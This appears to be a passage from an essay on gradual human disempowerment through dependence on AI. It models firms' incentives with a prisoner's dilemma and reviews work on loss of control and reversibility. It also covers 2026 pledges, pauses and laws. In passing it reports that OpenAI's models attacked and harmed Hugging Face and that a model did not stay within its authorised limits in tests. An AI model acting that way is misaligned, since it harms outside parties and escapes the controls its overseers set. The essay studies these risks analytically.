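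An invented example shows how this can happen even if nobody wants it. Two surveying firms share the work in a town, and each makes a profit of 10 a year. Each can keep enough trained staff to do the work without AI, or rebuild around an AI system and let those staff go. A firm that rebuilds while its rival doesn't takes 6 of the rival's profit. Rebuilding costs a firm 3 a year, because the supplier can raise its price once the firm cannot manage without the system. If both rebuild, neither takes business from the other, but each still pays the 3.

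| | B keeps its trained staff | B rebuilds around AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its trained staff** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 13 |
| **A rebuilds around AI** | A earns 13, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps its staff, A earns 13 by rebuilding and 10 by keeping its own. If B rebuilds, A earns 7 by rebuilding and 4 by keeping its staff. Whatever B does, A earns more by rebuilding, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rebuild and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept their staff. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever the business a firm can take from its rival is worth more than the cost of dependence.

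A law can change the result by fining any firm that can no longer do the work without AI. Suppose the fine is 4 a year. If its rival obeys the law, a firm now earns 9 by rebuilding and 10 by keeping its staff. If its rival doesn't, it earns 3 by rebuilding and 4 by keeping its staff. Both firms therefore keep their staff, earn 10 and pay no fine. This works only if the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 3, so with a fine of 4, inspectors must catch more than three in four offenders.

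A law that binds only firm A is worse for A than no law, because A earns 4 while B earns 13. A promise by A alone to hold back has the same effect. If both firms promise to hold back but nobody enforces this, each can still gain 3 by breaking its promise.

However, two firms that expect to compete for many years might manage without a law. If A breaks its promise, B can rebuild the next year, so A gains 3 once and then loses 3 every year. Keeping the promise pays if A values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. Such promises work best between a few rivals that can watch one another. They fail if a firm can rebuild in secret, or if a single year's lead can drive the other out of business.

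The example also assumes that AI only moves profit from one firm to the other. If AI also saved each firm 5 a year, both would earn 12 after rebuilding. The firms would be dependent and better off, and would have no reason to want a law, though their former staff might.

Lock-in makes a late law much harder to pass than an early one. Suppose that hiring and training people again costs a firm 3 for every year since it rebuilt around AI. If all firms returned to the old arrangement together, each firm's yearly profit would rise from 7 to 10, a gain of 30 over the next ten years. The return would cost each firm 6 after two years and 30 after ten, which would cancel the gain. From then on, firms that would once have welcomed the law would oppose it.

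### Resistance and other brakes

The example includes only the firms' calculations. It leaves out surveyors who strike, residents who protest, and politicians who win elections by promising to stop the rebuilding. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises recent accounts of slow AI catastrophe for similar omissions. He focuses on gradual disempowerment and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI pile up until society collapses. He says both describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the process, as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room gets warm.

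Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is that people act on their interpretation of a situation, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to stop it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the development of AI. This point could come before the technology reaches any threshold of its own.

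Beliefs have more effect once people organise. Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over studios' use of AI. He points out that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on the industry's growth, to organise against AI's opponents.

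Institutions also affect the outcome. Jedlička argues that the United States, the European Union and China will adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways because their laws and economies differ. His mechanisms also include path dependence and lock-in, which he stresses often result more from sunk costs, routines and chance than from technical merit. Before the Civil War, for example, American railways used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the Union's victory sped up the adoption of a single one.

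His last mechanisms are psychological. People may grow attached to AI systems that comfort them. In one study he describes, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. But people who feel their freedom is threatened often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. An AI system that watches and corrects people could provoke reactance.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organised conflict, and it seems unlikely that nobody would fight the decline. But several of his mechanisms could deepen dependence. Attachment makes people less willing to give up a system, loyalists would defend it, and lock-in makes it harder to leave. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that governments that suppress an uprising may end up stronger.

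The more serious difficulty is that Jedlička's examples all come from times when employers and governments needed people. The screenwriters won limits on the use of AI because the studios could not make films without them. If institutions stop needing people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, strikes will lose most of their force. His mechanisms therefore give more reason to expect resistance to work early than late. He accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them, and he warns against assuming that societies will always escape technological traps because they have so far.

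### AI as normal technology

AI may also change the world slowly enough for people to respond and keep control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it.

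The prediction depends on separating the stages by which a technology reaches people. In Narayanan's slides on the paper, large language models are an invention, while a code editor that uses one is a product. People then have to adopt the product, at first for simple purposes, and later change how they work to suit it. Each stage takes time. Narayanan also stresses that tests of a model don't show whether products based on it are useful. If he is right, a jump in test scores doesn't mean that offices will reorganize the following month, and legislators have time to act.

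The two have since clarified the scope of their claim. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the core of the thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, rather than any specific impact. The guide rejects scenarios of "fast takeoff", in which AI abilities increase suddenly, but describes the thesis as a very weak claim. That makes the thesis easier to accept but harder to test. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that they and Stephan Rabanser published work in February 2026 on measuring the gap between what AI can do and how reliably it does it. Reliability matters for dependence because a firm has a good reason to keep trained staff while its AI still fails unpredictably.

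Critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI may be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan himself expects AI to automate a broad range of work tasks and a growing share of whole occupations, which would make it an unusual technology however slowly it spread.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI use is spreading slowly among American firms, as the thesis predicts, but within half a year Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Evidently a company can pass through the stages very quickly when it builds the models, employs expert users and has no outside customers to answer to for its internal tools. Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from every effect of AI, since OpenAI's models attacked and harmed Hugging Face without Hugging Face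 having adopted anything.

The thesis is also less reassuring about dependence than about speed. Slow adoption gives people time to decide which conditions to set, but it doesn't make dependence easier to reverse. Electricity took decades to spread, and hardly any town could now do without it. People could also be disempowered gradually, without a fast takeoff.

### Influence lost for now and lost for good

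People may be unable to give up a technology without this being a disaster, and they may be able to regain influence they have lost over it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) counts humanity as permanently disempowered only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation alone does not meet this standard.

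Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to distinguish the claims. *H* is the influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people avoid permanent loss, given some hazardous process such as steadily handing decisions over to AI. A country under a dictatorship that its own army may soon overthrow has a low *H* but perhaps a fairly high *Q*. A prosperous democracy that is dismissing the last engineers able to run its power grid without AI may still have a high *H* while its *Q* falls. They offer no way to measure either quantity.

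Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that people's failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that they never will. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why people can no longer recover from it. This is a fair standard for judging such claims, but a poor rule for deciding when to act, because people could prove a loss permanent only when it was too late to use the proof.

An organisation may have the legal right to switch off an AI system, and physical access to the switch, but still depend on the system because it has no other way to provide an essential service. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice. They recommend keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, tested fallbacks and decisions that people can challenge. They warn that a fallback may rely on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace.

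### Could the planning office go back?

The rebuilt planning office would need several things in order to decide applications by hand again.

| What the office needs | Lost, but recoverable | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that people can read | Architects send only digital models, but their software can still print plans. | No available software can turn a model into a plan. |
| Past decisions | The supplier holds the archive and must hand it over on request. | The supplier has deleted the archive. |
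| People who can judge a plan | The two clerks, their former colleagues or a neighbouring town can train recruits. | Nobody anywhere can teach the work or relearn it. |
| Time to decide | The law allows three days, but legislators can restore the eight weeks. | Nobody who wants a longer limit can change the law. |
| Authority | The contract ties the council to the supplier for four more years. | The council cannot end the contract, and voters cannot replace the council. |

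Returning to human clerks would be slow even in the middle column. Suppose the town receives 1,000 applications a year, just enough for eight clerks to handle at 125 each. The system then fails permanently, and the two remaining clerks spend half their time for a year training six recruits. They decide only 125 applications between them that year, so 875 are waiting when the recruits are ready. The eight clerks can now keep up with new applications but cannot reduce the backlog. If the council hires a ninth clerk, clearing the backlog will take seven years.

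If the council instead keeps the system running while the recruits train, there is no backlog. A planned return is therefore much easier than a forced one, and the council should prepare for it while the system still works. For instance, it could have the office work without the system for one week a year. The clerks would fall behind, but the council would find out which plans nobody could read and which records nobody could open.

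Most of the losses in the right-hand column are less final than they look. An office that has lost its archive can slowly build up new precedents, and if nobody can teach the work, people might work it out again, as someone once did. Councillors who still have authority, money and time can replace almost everything else. But people who have lost authority cannot vote it back to themselves, so they would need some other form of power, such as doing work that the people in charge cannot do without.

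A town that has lost its skilled clerks can recruit from one that kept them. Jedlička predicts that countries will adopt AI at different speeds, which would make permanent loss of these skills less likely, even if every town in one country became dependent. The risk would be greater if all towns bought the same system within a few years.

The town might also regain its influence without giving up the software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. On its account, people can lose control at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. The clerks no longer control individual files, but the council may still control how tall houses are. The definition also requires that the council be able to change its goals. The council could keep the software permanently and still govern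 the town, as long as it could adopt a rule that the data format has no field for and get the supplier to implement it.

### What people expected before ChatGPT

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology specialists whether, by 2035, the designers of AI systems would let people easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 who responded, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie 2023, *The Future of Human Agency*).

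Pew Research Center warns that these figures represent only the people who took part, so they don't show what experts in general believed. Pew emailed more than 10,000 people and encouraged them to pass the invitation on. Participants were self-selected, and 73% of those who gave a location lived in North America. Pew also describes those who answered yes as people who "hope or expect" that humans will have control, so some of them may have been expressing a hope rather than a prediction.

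Many of those who answered no thought that powerful companies and governments had little incentive to give users control, and that users preferred convenience. Those who answered yes often expected customers to demand control or governments to require it. Jamais Cascio, a futurist quoted by Pew Research Center, thought that the most common situation in 2035 would be people wrongly believing they were in control. They would choose freely, but only from the options a system gave them. He also expected competition to favour AI wherever acting first brought a large advantage.

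Barrett Caldwell, an engineer at Purdue University, told Pew Research Center that people would probably be able to control important systems but mostly wouldn't bother unless it was cheap and easy. If he is correct, a legal right to refuse automation will achieve little on its own, and legislators should pay more attention to what happens when people make no choice. In a later Elon University poll of 1,005 Americans, reported in The Center Square's *Impact by AI on 12 core human capacities worsens by 2035*, more than half expected AI to do more harm than good over the next decade to core human capacities, including individual agency.

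### The pauses, pledges and laws of 2026

Events in 2026 gave some support to both sides. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-firm game predicts this, since a firm that holds back alone loses ground to its rival.

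Yet companies did stop some work without a law requiring it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer, six months after giving up the pledge. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

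The game can explain these pauses too. If the harm to a company from going ahead rises from 3 to 7 after an accident, the company does better to pause, whatever its rival does. So companies may hold back when the danger to themselves is obvious and immediate. The slow loss of other people's skills or influence does an AI company very little harm, and nothing in these events suggests that companies would pause to prevent it. The pauses also limited the development of new models without making any customer less dependent on the existing ones.

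In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down requires its rivals to slow down too. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. In the game, such promises have no effect unless the companies can see who breaks them and respond.

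Staff at AI companies also called for a more deliberate pace. They have influence because the companies still need them, but Anthropic's index suggests that this may not last. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, which gives no sign of a slowdown. However, the finding covers weeks both before and after Amodei's essay, so it doesn't show how the company responded to his call.

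Governments can apply the same rule to all competitors, as California did when it banned firing decisions made by AI alone. No employer in the state can gain an advantage over another by removing the human from that decision. But the rule protects workers only if the manager who signs has enough time and information to disagree. A manager who approves fifty dismissals in an afternoon may comply only formally, like the code reviewers who approved changes without comment.

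By contrast, the European Union has postponed the duties, including human oversight, that its AI Act imposes on systems it classes as high-risk. The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. Companies that expect the law may still prepare for it, but in the two-firm example, each year of waiting made the return more expensive. The delay to December 2027 gives employers sixteen more months in which they could let go of the people who know the work well enough to oversee it.
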